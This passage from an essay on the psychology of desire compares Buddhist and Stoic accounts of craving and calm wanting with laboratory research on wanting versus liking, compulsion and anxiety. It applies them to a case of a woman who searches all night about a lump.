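St. Jules counts the frantic woman's fear as one of the ways she cares about her life, but Buddhist and Stoic teachers regarded such fear as an illness. According to *Medical Analogies in Buddhist and Hellenistic Thought* (2010), Cicero called philosophy a medical science for the mind, and the Indian monk Śāntideva called the Buddha's teaching the only medicine for the world's ailments. Both groups still expected the cured patient to eat, work and look after her health, so they had to explain how her way of wanting these things differed from other people's.

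### Thirst and the desire to act well

The Buddha taught that suffering comes from taṇhā, which literally means "thirst" in Pali, the language of an early collection of Buddhist scriptures. Translators usually write "craving" but sometimes "desire", and many readers have concluded that Buddhists are supposed to want nothing. The Thai monk P. A. Payutto thinks this is plainly a mistake. In Buddhadhamma's *The Buddhist Teachings on Desire*, he contrasts taṇhā with chanda, a wholesome desire to act so that things reach a good state.

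On Payutto's account, craving follows automatically from feeling. When something pleases or displeases a person, she wants to have it or be rid of it, and she gets the sense of a self that she must gratify and protect. Chanda begins when she thinks about what would really be good, for herself or for anything else she is dealing with. Sarah sees a dirty floor, wants it clean, and enjoys sweeping it. Harry sweeps the same floor because his mother has promised him sweets. He takes no pleasure in the work, does it badly, and would stop if he could get the sweets some other way.

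Another of Payutto's examples is close to the lump case. A sick person has no appetite for her medicine, so her craving for pleasure gives her no reason to take it. She may take the same medicine in a panic, because a friend has frightened her with the thought of dying, or with a peaceful mind, because she has reflected on what it is for.

Payutto describes two desires here, though this looks like one desire held in two ways. The panicking patient wants her self to go on existing, and the peaceful one wants her body to be well. A detailed ranking can easily express Harry's desire, because he prefers sweets without sweeping to a clean floor without sweets. It is harder to think of an offer that the two patients would respond to differently, since survival and health mostly go together.

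Payutto adds in *Buddhist Economics* that craving has no limit, whereas the desire for well-being does. Someone who eats for her health will eventually have had enough, but someone who eats for the taste may keep eating until she is ill. This may explain the all-night search better than the economists' models of anxiety do, because an appointment satisfies the wish to look after one's health, while no web page could satisfy a wish to be safe for good.

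The Pali texts use chanda for both harmful and wholesome desire. In one discourse the Buddha calls it the root of suffering, with love for one's wife and children as the example. Yet it is also part of the effort he tells monks to make. Payutto knows these passages and proposes, for simplicity, to reserve the word for wholesome desire, as some later commentators did. Other commentators describe chanda as weak craving that becomes intense when it arises often, so chanda and craving would differ in strength and frequency.

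Webster's *The Philosophy of Desire in the Buddhist Pali Canon* discusses at length a third view, from a twelfth-century handbook of Buddhist psychology. The handbook classes chanda as ethically variable, so that a desire takes its moral quality from whatever else is in the mind at the time. Webster infers that the object of a desire doesn't by itself make the desire good or bad. This view is closer than anything in Payutto to the idea that a value can be held in different ways. But a defender of the action-based theory of desire could accept it, since it attributes the moral difference to what accompanies the desire.

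### Craving and clinging

Carlsmith uses "clinging" for both grabbing at things and refusing to let them go. Pali distinguishes these as craving and clinging (upādāna, which first meant fuel). In the Buddhist account of how suffering arises, feeling leads to craving, and craving leads to clinging. In *Epicurus and the Buddha on Desire*, Alwood (2025) complains that scholars of Buddhism often conflate craving with clinging. Alwood argues that the Buddha and the Greek philosopher Epicurus both advised people to avoid craving and clinging, and to get rid of some desires while cultivating others.

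The lump case shows why it is useful to distinguish craving from clinging. Webster compares craving to reaching for an object and clinging to holding on to it. Imagine again that two women each think of cancer 40 times in a night, with equal pain, but only one picks up her phone. In Webster's terms, both women crave safety each time, but the one who doesn't pick up her phone then lets go. If we had only one word for craving and clinging, we would have to say that the other woman craves more. A person can also cling to something she already has and therefore doesn't crave, such as her good health the week before she found the lump.

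Not all scholars draw the line here. In *Suffering and the Shape of Well-Being in Buddhist Ethics*, Harris (2014) describes clinging as an intensified desire in which a person actively seeks what she wants, so it differs from craving at least partly in strength.

On the Buddhist view Harris describes, an awakened person still enjoys the taste of an apple and still feels pain, but these feelings no longer lead to craving. The early scriptures mention the Buddha's illnesses and a splinter in his foot, though Buddhist authors disagree about whether awakened people feel mental pain. The view implies that feeling can occur without craving, and Carlsmith makes a similar claim about caring and clinging.

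Some of the evidence for it is reported experience. Bhaddiya, a king who had become a monk, kept exclaiming "what bliss" as he meditated. The other monks suspected him of daydreaming about his riches. He explained to the Buddha that as king he had constantly feared losing them, despite his guards, and that his mind was only now at ease. The story is easy to believe, but Bhaddiya gave up his kingdom along with his fear, so we can't learn from it whether he could have kept the kingdom without the fear.

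Harris finds two complaints about pleasure in Aśvaghoṣa's poem on the Buddha's life. The first is that nothing lasts. The young prince turns away from the women his father has sent him, saying that he would enjoy them if there were no old age, disease or death. The second is that desire grows as people feed it, so even lasting pleasures would not satisfy them. An early discourse illustrates this second complaint with a leper who gets some relief from scratching his sores but makes them worse. Like the leper, the searcher may get a moment's relief from each page and feel worse by morning.

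### Wanting to stop wanting

A person who tries to end desire seems to defeat herself, because she still desires to be without desire. Philosophers call this old objection the paradox of desire. In Reading Faithfully's *Saṁyutta Nikāya 51.15*, a brahmin raises it with Ānanda, the Buddha's attendant, who has just described a path for giving up desire. One step on that path, in the translation at Access to Insight, is concentration founded on desire, and the brahmin protests that such a path could never end. Ānanda asks whether he ever wanted to walk to the park and whether that desire faded once he got there, and the brahmin agrees that it did.

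The modern philosopher Wayne Alt gave much the same answer to A. L. Herman, who had revived the paradox. If I succeed in eliminating my other desires, I have what I wanted, so the desire to eliminate them goes too. John Visvader objected that a person could get rid of particular desires and still have a mind that would produce more.

Payutto replies that the wish for liberation is chanda, and that Buddhists are trying to end only taṇhā. Ānanda can't have been relying on this distinction, since the Pali uses chanda both for the desire to be given up and for the desire used to give it up. In another discourse he says that even craving can help, as when a monk hears that someone else has attained liberation, craves it for himself, and some time later abandons craving with the help of that craving. Webster thinks craving can take a person only a little way toward liberation.

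The two replies solve different problems. Ānanda shows that a desire can bring about its own end, which answers the logical puzzle. This doesn't help someone lying awake and desperate to relax, because her desperation keeps her from relaxing. She needs something like Payutto's distinction, which allows for wanting calm without being frantic about it.

### Craving and contentment in a utility function

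The economist Harald Wiese has tried to put Payutto's ideas into the standard theory of how households choose. Wiese (2011), in *Moderation, contentment, work, and alms*, begins with a person who divides her resources between meditation, M, and food, F. Her utility is

M^c × F^t, where c + t = 1.

The exponents equal the shares of her resources that she spends on each. Someone moved only by craving has t = 1 and never meditates, and someone with c = ¾ spends three quarters of her resources on meditation.

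When Wiese's model includes leisure and paid work, it has the odd result that the Buddhist layperson works and consumes more than the craving person. The craving person cares equally about leisure and consumption, so she rests for 12 hours a day and works for 12. The layperson finds work less unpleasant. She rests for about 7 hours, meditates for about 3½ and works for nearly 14. The numbers are only illustrative, but all the model keeps of Payutto's distinction is that people moved by craving and people moved by chanda want different things, or the same things in different proportions.

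Contentment is harder to fit into a preference ranking. Payutto's contented person is happier with the same possessions, so Wiese multiplies that person's whole utility function by a larger number. But this only changes the unit of utility, so it doesn't affect the person's ranking or choices between gambles.

Wiese treats bad things similarly, citing the meditation teacher Shinzen Young's formula that suffering equals pain times resistance. Suppose a woman's utilities for health, early-treated cancer and late-found cancer are 0, −40 and −100, and meditation cuts her resistance to a fifth of what it was. Her utilities become 0, −8 and −20, but she would still choose a gamble between health and late-found cancer over certain early-treated cancer only if the chance of health were above 60%. If her resistance falls by the same proportion for everything, none of her choices change. If it falls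 only for cancer, she will give up less sleep and money to avoid cancer, which means she cares about it less. The formula cannot describe Carlsmith's calm woman, who puts down her phone and cares as much as before.

Contentment does affect choice in a later version of the model, where meditation produces it. If meditation has the effect that Wiese's figures imply, even a person with no taste for it would meditate for eight hours a day. The model then treats calm as another outcome to seek, as Kőszegi's model treats anxiety as another outcome to avoid. Wiese also mentions the philosopher Archie Bahm, who argued that taṇhā and chanda differ only in degree. If Bahm is right, the model leaves out less than it seems to.

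### Health as a preferred indifferent

The Stoics, whose school began in Athens around 300 BC, held that only virtue is good and only vice is bad. They called health an indifferent because they thought it contributes nothing to happiness. But health suits human nature, so they considered it a "preferred" indifferent, which a wise person will select when she can. To desire health, in the Stoics' sense, is to pursue it as a good. They thought the judgement that health is a good was false and caused much fear. In Cicero's *On Ends*, the Stoic speaker compares the wise person to an archer who does everything he can to hit the target. The archer's ultimate aim is to shoot well, and he selects hitting the target but does not desire it.

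Suppose one woman desires health as a good and another only selects it. Both could have the preference ranking and the 60% tipping point from the cancer example, and they would see the doctor on the same day. Yet their attitudes to health would differ as much as Carlsmith's view requires.

The women's rankings differ once virtue is involved. If they could get an earlier appointment by lying about their symptoms, at the expense of someone sicker, the Stoic would refuse however much it improved her chances, while the other woman might be tempted. A ranking of all outcomes would therefore show part of the difference between them, since the Stoic's would give virtue lexicographic priority over health.

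The Stoics also explain calm in a way that Carlsmith would not accept. Their wise woman is calm because she believes that cancer is not really bad, whereas Carlsmith's calm woman grants that it would be terrible. According to Indian Philosophy Blog's *Aristotelian vs. Buddhist eudaimonia* (2020), the Pali texts repeatedly describe the things people ordinarily desire as unworthy of desire, which sets them, like the Stoics, apart from Aristotle. A monk or a Stoic who becomes calm has therefore usually changed his mind about what matters, so we can't credit his calm solely to how he wants things.

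### Feeling nothing, or recovering

It is even less certain that either tradition would leave a person's love for her family unchanged. Wong (2006), in *Attachment and Detachment in Daoism, Buddhism, and Stoicism*, distinguishes two possible meanings of detachment. Martha Nussbaum reads the Stoics as telling us to root out special feeling for particular people, while Lawrence Becker reads them as telling us to "encapsulate" it, so that losing someone does only limited damage to the rest of our lives.

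Wong prefers resilience, because a life without special feeling for anyone would lose too much of its value and perhaps of its humanity. This seems right, and it agrees with Scheffler's view that valuing something includes being open to emotions about it. A resilient mother can be afraid for her child and grieve for him. But Wong asks how she can hold her child close to her heart without being extremely vulnerable to his death. He doubts that such strong feelings can be sealed off as Becker suggests, and looks to the *Zhuangzi*, a Daoist classic, for a better idea of what resilient attachment would feel like.

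Clinging, as Carlsmith describes it, is also somewhat different from resilience. It concerns how a person feels about what she wants, often before anything has happened, while resilience concerns how she recovers from a loss. Someone could worry all night about a lump and then cope well with the diagnosis.

### Whether caring is part of the problem

Carlsmith proposed non-clinging as a reading of the Buddha but admitted that it might not be accurate. One reader of the essay, a Zen practitioner who disclaimed scholarly authority, thought the reading superficial. The practitioner understands dukkha, the Pali word for suffering, as basic to being alive. On this view, a living thing constantly compares how things are with how they should be and acts to close the gap, much as a thermostat does. Caring about an outcome is an example of this, so caring itself is part of the origin of suffering.

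According to the practitioner, people can free themselves in two ways. The easier one is to stop suffering about their suffering, which already helps a great deal. The other, which is much harder to reach, is to stop the comparison altogether in meditation. Carlsmith's calm woman would have done only the first.

Another reader replied that someone who had stopped comparing would presumably be indifferent between outcomes, which Carlsmith wanted to avoid. As a way out, the same reader suggested that a person might favour some actions over others without checking whether they succeed, such as jumping when she sees red and running when she sees blue. This is a little like Cicero's archer, except that the archer looks at the target. Acting without checking would be a poor way to treat cancer, because a doctor has to see whether the treatment is working.

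The objection has a good deal of support as a reading of Buddhism. The Buddha named love for one's family as a root of suffering, and Śāntideva praised the monk who lives alone at the foot of a tree. But Webster suggests that even the Buddha may have had chanda, since compassion moved him to teach. Carlsmith has met both attitudes among Buddhists and thinks they are different strands of the tradition. Even if the Buddha wanted people to give up both caring and clinging, the distinction between them could still be real.

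### What the agreement is worth

Buddhists, Stoics and Epicureans disagreed about much else, but all contrasted an agitated way of wanting with a calm one. Their agreement makes it less likely that Carlsmith's distinction reflects only the habits of modern people who meditate and read essays online. It gives much less support to any particular explanation of the difference, because the three schools explained it differently. Buddhists blamed ignorance about the self and about how long things last, Stoics blamed a false belief about what is good, and Epicureans blamed groundless opinions about what we need. Carlsmith doubts that clinging rests on any single mistake, and finds that different remedies work for different people and at different times.

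The testimony also comes from an unusual group. Monks and philosophers learned the vocabulary of craving and calm from their teachers before using it to describe their own minds, and those who practised for years but stayed anxious had less reason to write about it. Many also changed their homes, work and company at the same time as they changed how they wanted things. Nobody seems to have checked whether Bhaddiya would give up as much to avoid an illness after leaving his palace as he would have before.

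## Laboratory experiments on wanting, liking, compulsion and worry

In a laboratory, researchers can sometimes change one component of wanting while the others stay the same, whereas nobody could take away Bhaddiya's fear and leave him his kingdom. They have mostly worked with rats, drugs, food and small sums of money, so their results bear on the lump case only by analogy. But the experiments can test an assumption behind most explanations of the all-night search, that people pursue things because they expect them to be good or useful.

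### Wanting more without liking more

A person who reaches for chocolate usually expects it to be good, feels drawn to it and then enjoys it. The neuroscientist Kent Berridge has argued since the late 1980s that these are separate processes. The first is cognitive wanting. According to *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, it rests on memories and on expectations about what an action will bring. The second is incentive salience, or cue-triggered wanting. It comes in short bursts when someone meets or vividly imagines a cue she associates with a reward, and it makes the cue itself attractive and hard to ignore. The third is liking, the pleasure of having the thing.

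Berridge and Aldridge relate this to four senses of utility that Daniel Kahneman and colleagues distinguished in 1997. Predicted utility is how good a person expects an outcome to be, decision utility is how much her choices favour it, experienced utility is how good it feels when it happens, and remembered utility is how good it seems to her afterwards. Cue-triggered wanting is a form of decision utility. The four normally agree, so experimenters have to look for conditions in which they differ.

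The first such condition was a lack of dopamine, a chemical messenger that most researchers in the 1980s believed caused pleasure. Terry Robinson and Berridge (2024), in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, recall how Berridge came to doubt this. Rats, like human babies, lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones. When experimenters destroyed 98–99% of the dopamine in the relevant parts of rats' brains, the animals never ate or drank of their own accord, but still licked their lips when someone put sugar solution in their mouths. Stimulating the dopamine system made other rats pursue food harder without making them like it more.

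Studies of people provide similar evidence. Patients with Parkinson's disease, who lack dopamine, rate milkshakes as highly as other people do. Up to 45% of those who take drugs that directly stimulate dopamine receptors may develop strong new urges, which can lead to compulsive gambling, shopping or sex. In a ten-year study of drinkers, those who developed an alcohol disorder came to want alcohol more, while their liking for it stayed high and stable. To explain addiction, Robinson and Berridge argue that repeated drug use makes the dopamine system in vulnerable people react more and more strongly to cues for the drug, whether or not the drug still gives as much pleasure.

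The human evidence depends on how researchers measure wanting, and each method has a weakness. *Guidelines for assessment of affect-related constructs* points out that some researchers infer wanting from how hard a person will work for something, which is little help if the aim is to explain her behaviour. Others ask her how much she wants to eat an item right now, but her answer may express a judgement as much as an urge. Others scan people's brains while showing them pictures of food, but according to *What a stimulus predicts, not what it depicts, determines striatal reward signals*, a picture that doesn't predict any food may not make them want anything.

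### A cue for something disgusting

On the most common account of learning, a cue becomes attractive because good things have followed it. Mike Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, tested whether a cue could become attractive when only bad things had followed it. (This is a different Robinson.) They trained about a dozen rats with metal levers that slid out of the wall. After one lever appeared, a tube in the rat's mouth delivered a solution three times as salty as seawater. After a second lever, the tube delivered sugar, and after a third, nothing. The rats soon approached and nibbled the sugar lever and turned away from the salt lever, and some pressed themselves against the opposite wall.

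After at least 50 such pairings, the experimenters gave the rats injections that imitate the bodily signals of salt deficiency, a state the animals had never been in. The next day they presented the levers without any solution. The rats went straight to the salt lever, sniffed it and nibbled it, although that much salt had always tasted disgusting to them. Their behaviour towards the other two levers didn't change. Once their sodium levels had recovered, the salt lever lost much of its attraction.

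This is good evidence that wanting doesn't simply reflect the value an animal has learned from experience. It doesn't separate wanting from liking, because more than 80% of the rats also made the lip-licking face at the salt lever, and they clearly liked the solution when they tasted it again later that day. A preference theorist can also accommodate the result easily. *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning* applies a utility function in which the value of salt depends on how much sodium the body has. Redescribing the options, as discussed earlier, gives a single consistent ranking, with "salt when short of sodium" above no salt and "salt when not short of it" below. The principle behind this ranking is independently plausible, since animals need sodium to live. Dopamine activity fits it too. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* reports that rats' dopamine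 neurons fell below their normal activity when the animals tasted salt in an ordinary state, but after sodium loss responded to it even more strongly than they had to sugar.

Philosophers disagree about what such findings imply for desire in general. *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire* amends Arpaly and Schroeder's theory to say that people desire something when they predict, in the right way, that they will find it rewarding. Berridge (2023) argues that desire is distinct from prediction, and that an animal can desire even an outcome it remembers as bad and predicts will be bad. The salt experiment doesn't settle this, because although the rats remembered the solution as disgusting, their faces suggest that some part of the brain was already predicting that it would taste good. A clearer test would need an object that is still unpleasant when the animal gets it.

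### Pursuing an object that hurts

Warlow, Naffziger and Berridge (2020), in *The central amygdala recruits mesocorticolimbic circuitry for pursuit of reward or pain*, exposed rats to a metal rod that gave a painful shock. They first infected neurons in the rats' central amygdala, a small brain region involved in both fear and reward, with a virus that made the neurons fire in response to light. Whenever a rat came within two centimetres of the rod, a laser shone through a fibre implanted in its brain. Control rats had the same surgery and laser, but their virus didn't make neurons respond to light.

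The main comparison was between 16 stimulated rats and 6 controls. The controls touched the rod once or twice and then kept as far away as they could, and most of them kicked bedding over it, as rats do to threats. The stimulated rats touched it an average of five times in the first 20-minute session, seven in the second and eight in the third. Many chewed it and were shocked on the mouth. When the experimenters put a barrier in the way, all five rats they tested climbed over it to reach the rod. Rats also worked to hear a sound they had learned to associate with the rod.

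The shocks still seem to have hurt the stimulated rats, which flinched as much as the controls did and soon started avoiding the rod when the laser was off. Warlow and colleagues also report that when the rats approached the rod, they sniffed it from very close, sometimes holding back a paw as if to avoid a shock, until a nose or paw came too near. They didn't throw themselves on it as if they wanted pain. Warlow and colleagues remark that wanting something that hurts may not be the same as wanting to be hurt. The lump case is similar, since someone who reads about tumours all night is drawn to the subject of cancer without wanting cancer or enjoying what she reads.

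Nguyen and Berridge (2025), in *Wanting what hurts*, repeated the experiment with more rats and found evidence that the rats weren't just putting up with the shocks to get the laser. The two groups that were attracted to the rod (26 and 19 rats) received about 14 shocks a session, compared with fewer than 2 for the controls. A rat that wanted only the laser could have got it by staying within two centimetres of the rod without touching it, but none did. A dummy rod that triggered the laser without giving shocks was no more attractive to them than to the controls. Some of the rats never worked for the laser on its own, yet repeatedly went to the shock rod.

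The last of these findings is weaker than the others. When the experimenters turned the laser back on after a day without it, rats that had worked for the laser touched the rod about 16 times in one group and 15 in the other, while rats that had declined to work for it touched the rod about 10 and 9 times. Neither difference was statistically significant, but only 7 and 4 rats had declined, so the test could easily have missed a real difference. The appeal of the stimulation may therefore explain part of the attraction to the rod, but it can't easily explain why the dummy rod failed.

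Nguyen and Berridge suggest that the stimulation makes an object attractive only if the object already provokes a strong reaction, pleasant or unpleasant. Warlow and colleagues' results with sugar and cocaine fit this suggestion. Control rats chose the two about equally often, while rats whose laser came on with one of them chose that one about 87% of the time, whether it was sugar or cocaine. But when a tone announced a shock that the rats couldn't escape, the same stimulation made them freeze for longer. Whether the stimulation produced pursuit or fear depended on the situation, perhaps in part on whether the rat could control the shocks, so it didn't add a fixed amount of attraction to whatever came with it.

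### Berridge's critics

Edmund Rolls doubts that wanting and liking need separate explanations. According to *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, genes specify certain things as goals, and a single specification makes an animal both work for the goal and feel pleasure on reaching it. This account is simple, since only one system would have to evolve, and it explains well why wanting and liking usually go together. But a simple system can still break down, and we might expect it to under conditions such as addiction or laser stimulation of the amygdala.

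In *The affective gradient hypothesis*, Shenhav goes further and proposes that feeling is the only form of value that drives action. One experiment that Terry Robinson and Berridge describe is hard to reconcile with this. Cocaine users could press one button for cocaine or another for salt water. The cocaine dose was too low to produce any feeling they could report or any detectable change in heart rate or blood pressure. The users insisted that both buttons were worthless and that they were trying them equally, but they pressed the cocaine button more. Shenhav could reply that feelings can guide people without their noticing, but it is then hard to say how an unnoticed feeling differs from Berridge's cue-triggered wanting.

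Another reply accepts that there are two processes but not that there are two kinds of value. *Liking as an early and editable draft of long run affective value* (2022) proposes that the pleasure of a taste is a quick guess at how much good the food will do. The body can't measure that until it has digested the meal, but the animal has to decide before then whether to take another bite. The guess is usually accurate, and when it isn't, the food's real nutritional value should determine what the animal finally chooses. Wanting and liking could then diverge even if both were estimates of the same quantity. This account is persuasive for flavour, but it is less obvious what single quantity could lie behind a rat's attraction to a rod that shocks it.

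### Acting against an accurate belief

If a searcher admits that nothing she reads will matter before her appointment, a preference theorist has to explain her searching by a hidden false belief or an additional desire. Experiments on compulsion suggest another explanation, that beliefs people sincerely hold can stop guiding their actions.

Vaghi and colleagues (2017), in *Compulsivity Reveals a Novel Dissociation between Action and Confidence*, compared about two dozen people who had obsessive-compulsive disorder with a similar number who didn't. On a screen, particles flew from the centre of a circle to its edge. Before each one, the participant placed a bucket where she expected it to land and said how confident she was. The particles landed around one spot, which occasionally moved. A sensible player barely moves the bucket after a near miss, but moves it a long way after a surprising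 miss that suggests the spot has moved.

The patients' confidence rose and fell much as other people's did, so they seem to have understood the situation equally well. But they moved the bucket too much after small misses, as if they had no confidence in what they had learned. The weaker the link between a patient's confidence and her movements, the more severe her symptoms were.

In *Enhanced Avoidance Habits in Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder* (2014), Claire Gillan and colleagues taught 25 patients and 25 controls to press a pedal in time to prevent a shock to the wrist. After the participants had practised a great deal, the experimenters disconnected one wrist from the device so that it could no longer be shocked. The patients kept pressing for that wrist more than the controls did, and the extra presses went with an urge to respond, not with fear. The patients expected a shock no more than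 the controls did, so a person can take a precaution that she knows is useless.

Gillan and colleagues explain this as habit taking over from goal-directed control, in which a person acts on what she currently wants and what she thinks her actions will achieve. In *Characterizing a Psychiatric Symptom Dimension Related to Deficits in Goal-Directed Control* (2016), they tested the idea on more than a thousand people online. In each round, a participant made a choice that usually led to one of two second stages and occasionally to the other. Suppose she chose A, landed by rare chance in the stage that normally follows B, and won a reward there. Someone who plans ahead will now try B, because it is more likely to lead back to that stage, while someone who only repeats whatever was rewarded will choose A again. People who reported more compulsive behaviour and intrusive thoughts planned ahead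 less. Anxiety and depression were not clearly connected with planning in this way, so a very anxious person need not be compulsive, and the searcher may have a problem that many worried people don't.

Terry Robinson and Berridge think researchers are too quick to call such behaviour habit. An action that continues after its goal has lost its value might be automatic, but the person might also have a strong urge to perform it, as the patients at the pedal reported. People with addictions also invent new ways of getting money and finding a dealer, which a fixed routine couldn't produce. Similarly, typing fresh questions into a search engine looks like motivated behaviour, while rereading the same three pages looks more like habit. *The Addict in Us all* offers another account of how something useless might come to attract a person. It argues that when dopamine makes a rat want a food in the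 long term, the rat comes to want the food for its own sake, without first coming to believe that the food will benefit it. If searching brought relief on a few early nights, a woman might likewise come to want to search, with no belief about what it would achieve. Uncertainty could strengthen the desire, since rats are more attracted to a cue that is followed by food half the time than to one that always is.

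These findings mean we don't have to explain every fruitless search by a false belief, but they don't show that false beliefs are rare. When Seow and Gillan (2020) gave the bucket task to 437 people online, they again found a weaker link between confidence and action in those with more obsessive-compulsive symptoms. But the link was also weaker in people with several other kinds of symptoms, and the most compulsive participants were overconfident and used evidence poorly when revising their confidence. Beliefs were therefore part of the problem in that sample. Sincere reports can also be wrong, as the cocaine users' were about which button they preferred. So when a searcher says she knows the next page won't help, she is giving good but not conclusive evidence of what guides her actions.

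Some theorists deny that even addiction is compulsive, because people with addictions respond to costs and rewards and can often resist. Robinson and Berridge accept these facts but propose a motivational kind of compulsion that "distorts the mechanisms of choice and carries choice with it". A starving person may refuse food for a while if the penalty for eating is high enough, but food comes to fill her thoughts and dreams. On this view, the searcher might put down her phone at once if her child cried and still be acting compulsively when she picked it up again.

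### Anxiety and the size of a risk

Notebaert, Masschelein and colleagues, in *To risk or not to risk*, found that anxious people took precautions selectively, whereas we might expect them to do so indiscriminately if anxiety distorts people's choices. They chose 76 psychology students who had scored in the top or bottom third of a much larger group on a questionnaire about how anxious they generally were. In each round, students might hear a burst of noise through headphones. The shade of one rectangle showed how likely the noise was, from 20% to 100%, and the shade of another showed how loud it would be, from 60 to 100 decibels. Students could spend a virtual coin to cancel the noise, but they would then have no coin for the next two rounds, so it made sense to save it for serious threats.

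The size of a risk depends on its likelihood multiplied by its severity. If we number the levels of each from one to five, a certain but very quiet noise scores 5 × 1 = 5, and a medium chance of a medium-loud noise scores 3 × 3 = 9. Adding the levels instead would give both a score of 6. The students' use of the coin followed the product, beyond the separate effects of likelihood and loudness, and followed it more closely among the highly anxious.

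This supports Kurth's view that anxiety can help people take appropriate care. But the anxious students may also have minded the noise more, which would have given them more reason to spend their coins well. The analysis allowed for individual differences in dislike of noise, but if anxious people as a group dislike it more, it would still be hard to tell a better sense of proportion from a stronger desire. The task was also easier for anxious people than ordinary life is, because they were told how large each risk was and had a precaution that always worked, which left them nothing to check afterwards.

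An experiment with money, reported in 2026, had a less flattering result. In it, 526 American adults chose between pairs of urns filled with blue and red marbles, knowing the odds and the prizes. For one group, blue meant winning and red meant losing. One urn, for example, gave a 50% chance of winning $0.50 and otherwise lost $0.25, which is worth 12.5 cents on average. Another might give a 40% chance of winning $3.25 and otherwise lose $1.65. This urn is the better choice on average because it is worth 0.4 × 3.25 − 0.6 × 1.65, or 31 cents. If its chance of winning falls to 20%, it loses 67 cents on average.

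When they could lose money, people were generally cautious and paid close attention to such differences. The more anxious and depressed they were, the less reliably they chose the urn with the better average. When they could only win, distress made no difference. The possibility of loss seems to have interfered with the weighing itself, which is what Carlsmith says clinging does. If distressed people just had a stronger desire not to lose, we would expect them to choose more cautiously, not less consistently. But the sums were tiny, and the measure of distress combined anxiety with depression, which can make people careless for other reasons. The study also compared different people at one time, so the distress may not have caused the poor choices.

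### The case for a common currency

Several processes may contribute to wanting, but a person still has to make a single choice, such as whether to pick up her phone at three in the morning. Economists have long argued that people must in effect place unlike things on one scale to choose between them, and some neuroscientists think they have found that scale in the brain.

In *The Root of All Value* (2012), Dino Levy and Paul Glimcher combined data from 13 brain-imaging studies in which people valued different kinds of reward, such as money and food. Activity in one part of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, low behind the forehead, rose with how much a person valued a reward, whatever the reward was. If equally valued snacks and sums of money produce equal activity there, the region could work as a common currency, letting a person compare a sandwich with five dollars by comparing two levels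 of activity. Levy and Glimcher took this as a biological foundation for standard economic theory.

Benjamin Hayden and Yael Niv reject this in *The Case Against Economic Values in the Orbitofrontal Cortex (or Anywhere Else in the Brain)* (2021). They accept that the activity of many neurons rises and falls with value. But valuable things also attract attention and prompt action, so those neurons may be responding to something that accompanies value rather than to value itself. They also point out that a person can choose without computing how good anything is. She can follow a rule of thumb, such as picking the brand she recognises. Or she can learn a policy directly, becoming a little more likely to repeat an action after a good result and less likely after a bad one. If her choices are consistent, an economist can describe her by a utility function, but the function may not correspond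 to anything inside her.

The second argument is stronger. It resembles the point that von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem shows only that numbers can represent certain preferences. But Hayden and Niv offer an alternative more than a refutation. Someone choosing between a sandwich and a massage for the first time has no policy for that choice, and presumably she compares how much she would enjoy each. People may use a common scale for new or difficult choices and policies for familiar ones. The searcher has picked up her phone at night many times, so a learned policy fits her better than it fits someone deciding for the first time whether to have an operation.

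### Values that people won't sell

If all values were on one scale, enough money should outweigh any of them. Gregory Berns and colleagues tested this in *The Price of Your Soul* (2012). Thirty-two adults each lay in a brain scanner, read statements about themselves and chose between pairs of opposites. Some statements were trivial, such as being a tea drinker, and others concerned subjects such as religious belief or the killing of innocent people. Afterwards, each participant could earn up to $100 in an optional auction by signing a document that contradicted one of her choices. The researchers counted a value as sacred if the participant refused to sell it at any price.

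Sacred values were associated with more activity in the left temporoparietal junction and the ventrolateral prefrontal cortex, two regions that other studies have linked to retrieving rules. Berns and colleagues concluded that people apply such values as rules about right and wrong instead of weighing costs and benefits. This plausibly describes how it feels to refuse, but the scans are indirect evidence because those regions are active in many other tasks too. Refusing to sell at $100 also doesn't show that someone isn't weighing costs and benefits, since they might accept $10,000.

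A clinging person seems to treat an outcome as one she must avoid no matter what. A very strong desire or a lexicographic ranking could explain this, and so could a rule. Unlike the other two, a rule such as "always have a lump examined" doesn't specify how much she should give up for a little more safety. It requires one particular action, and she has complied once she has made the appointment. This describes the calm person rather well. The searcher might also be following a rule, perhaps "don't sleep until you are sure", but no number of web pages can satisfy it.

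### How several sources can produce one choice

Even if Levy and Glimcher are right that every option receives a single value just before a person chooses, that value could have several sources. Two women at midnight might each value searching three points more than sleeping. One is curious and expects to learn something worth three points. The other expects searching to leave her two points worse off, but the sight of her phone exerts a pull worth five. Measuring only the final value with a scanner, or observing only that choice as an economist might, would reveal no difference between them. If someone moves both phones to the kitchen and the second woman's pull falls from five points to one, she will favour sleep by one point, while the first woman will still fetch her phone.

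A common scale at the moment of choice therefore gives no reason to expect only one dimension of wanting before it. Experimenters tell the sources of wanting apart by changing one of them, as they did with the rats' sodium levels and the laser. But the sources probably don't simply add up. The laser greatly increased the rats' attraction to the shock rod but had no effect on their attraction to the dummy rod, and a salt lever attracts a rat only when the rat is short of salt. So even if the total is a single number, we may not be able to say how much each source contributes. If Hayden and Niv are right that there is no such total, choices can still be consistent enough for a ranking to represent them, but we can learn even less from the ranking about how the person arrived at them.

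The blog post *Wanting vs. Liking Revisited* concludes from similar evidence that talk of preferences is not very useful. It gives the example of someone who hates every second at a slot machine but stays so as not to miss the jackpot, and asks whether this person is a gambling addict or just enjoys winning jackpots. One reader answered that the future can turn out in only one way, so people still have to choose how to steer it, even if their psychology contains no ready-made preference. That is a good reason to want a ranking, but it doesn't tell the gambler whether to base it on what draws him, what he enjoys or what he thinks worthwhile. The second woman at midnight has the same problem. A ranking based on what she does while the phone is beside her would put searching first, while one based on what she expects to do her good would put sleep first.

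## Questionnaires and treatment trials

Questionnaires let psychologists study things that people have cared about for years, such as a sport or the climate, and not just sugar, shocks and small sums of money. Psychologists usually learn only which answers correlate, but that bears on Burdman's question of whether the dimensions of a desire's strength rise and fall together. Treatment trials come closest to the lump case, because they try to change how patients worry about their own lives.

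### One strength of attitude or many

Psychologists often use factor analysis to decide whether several questions measure the same thing. They look for a small number of unobserved quantities, called factors, that could produce the correlations between people's answers to different questions. A question's loading is its correlation with a factor. If a single factor explains why the answers go together, the correlation between any two questions should equal the product of their loadings. With loadings of 0.8 and 0.7, for example, it should be 0.56. If the actual correlation is 0.2, and other pairs of questions are as far off, one factor is not enough. An important limit of the method for studying clinging is that it describes how people differ from one another, so two distinct things that usually occur together, as height and weight do, may look like one.

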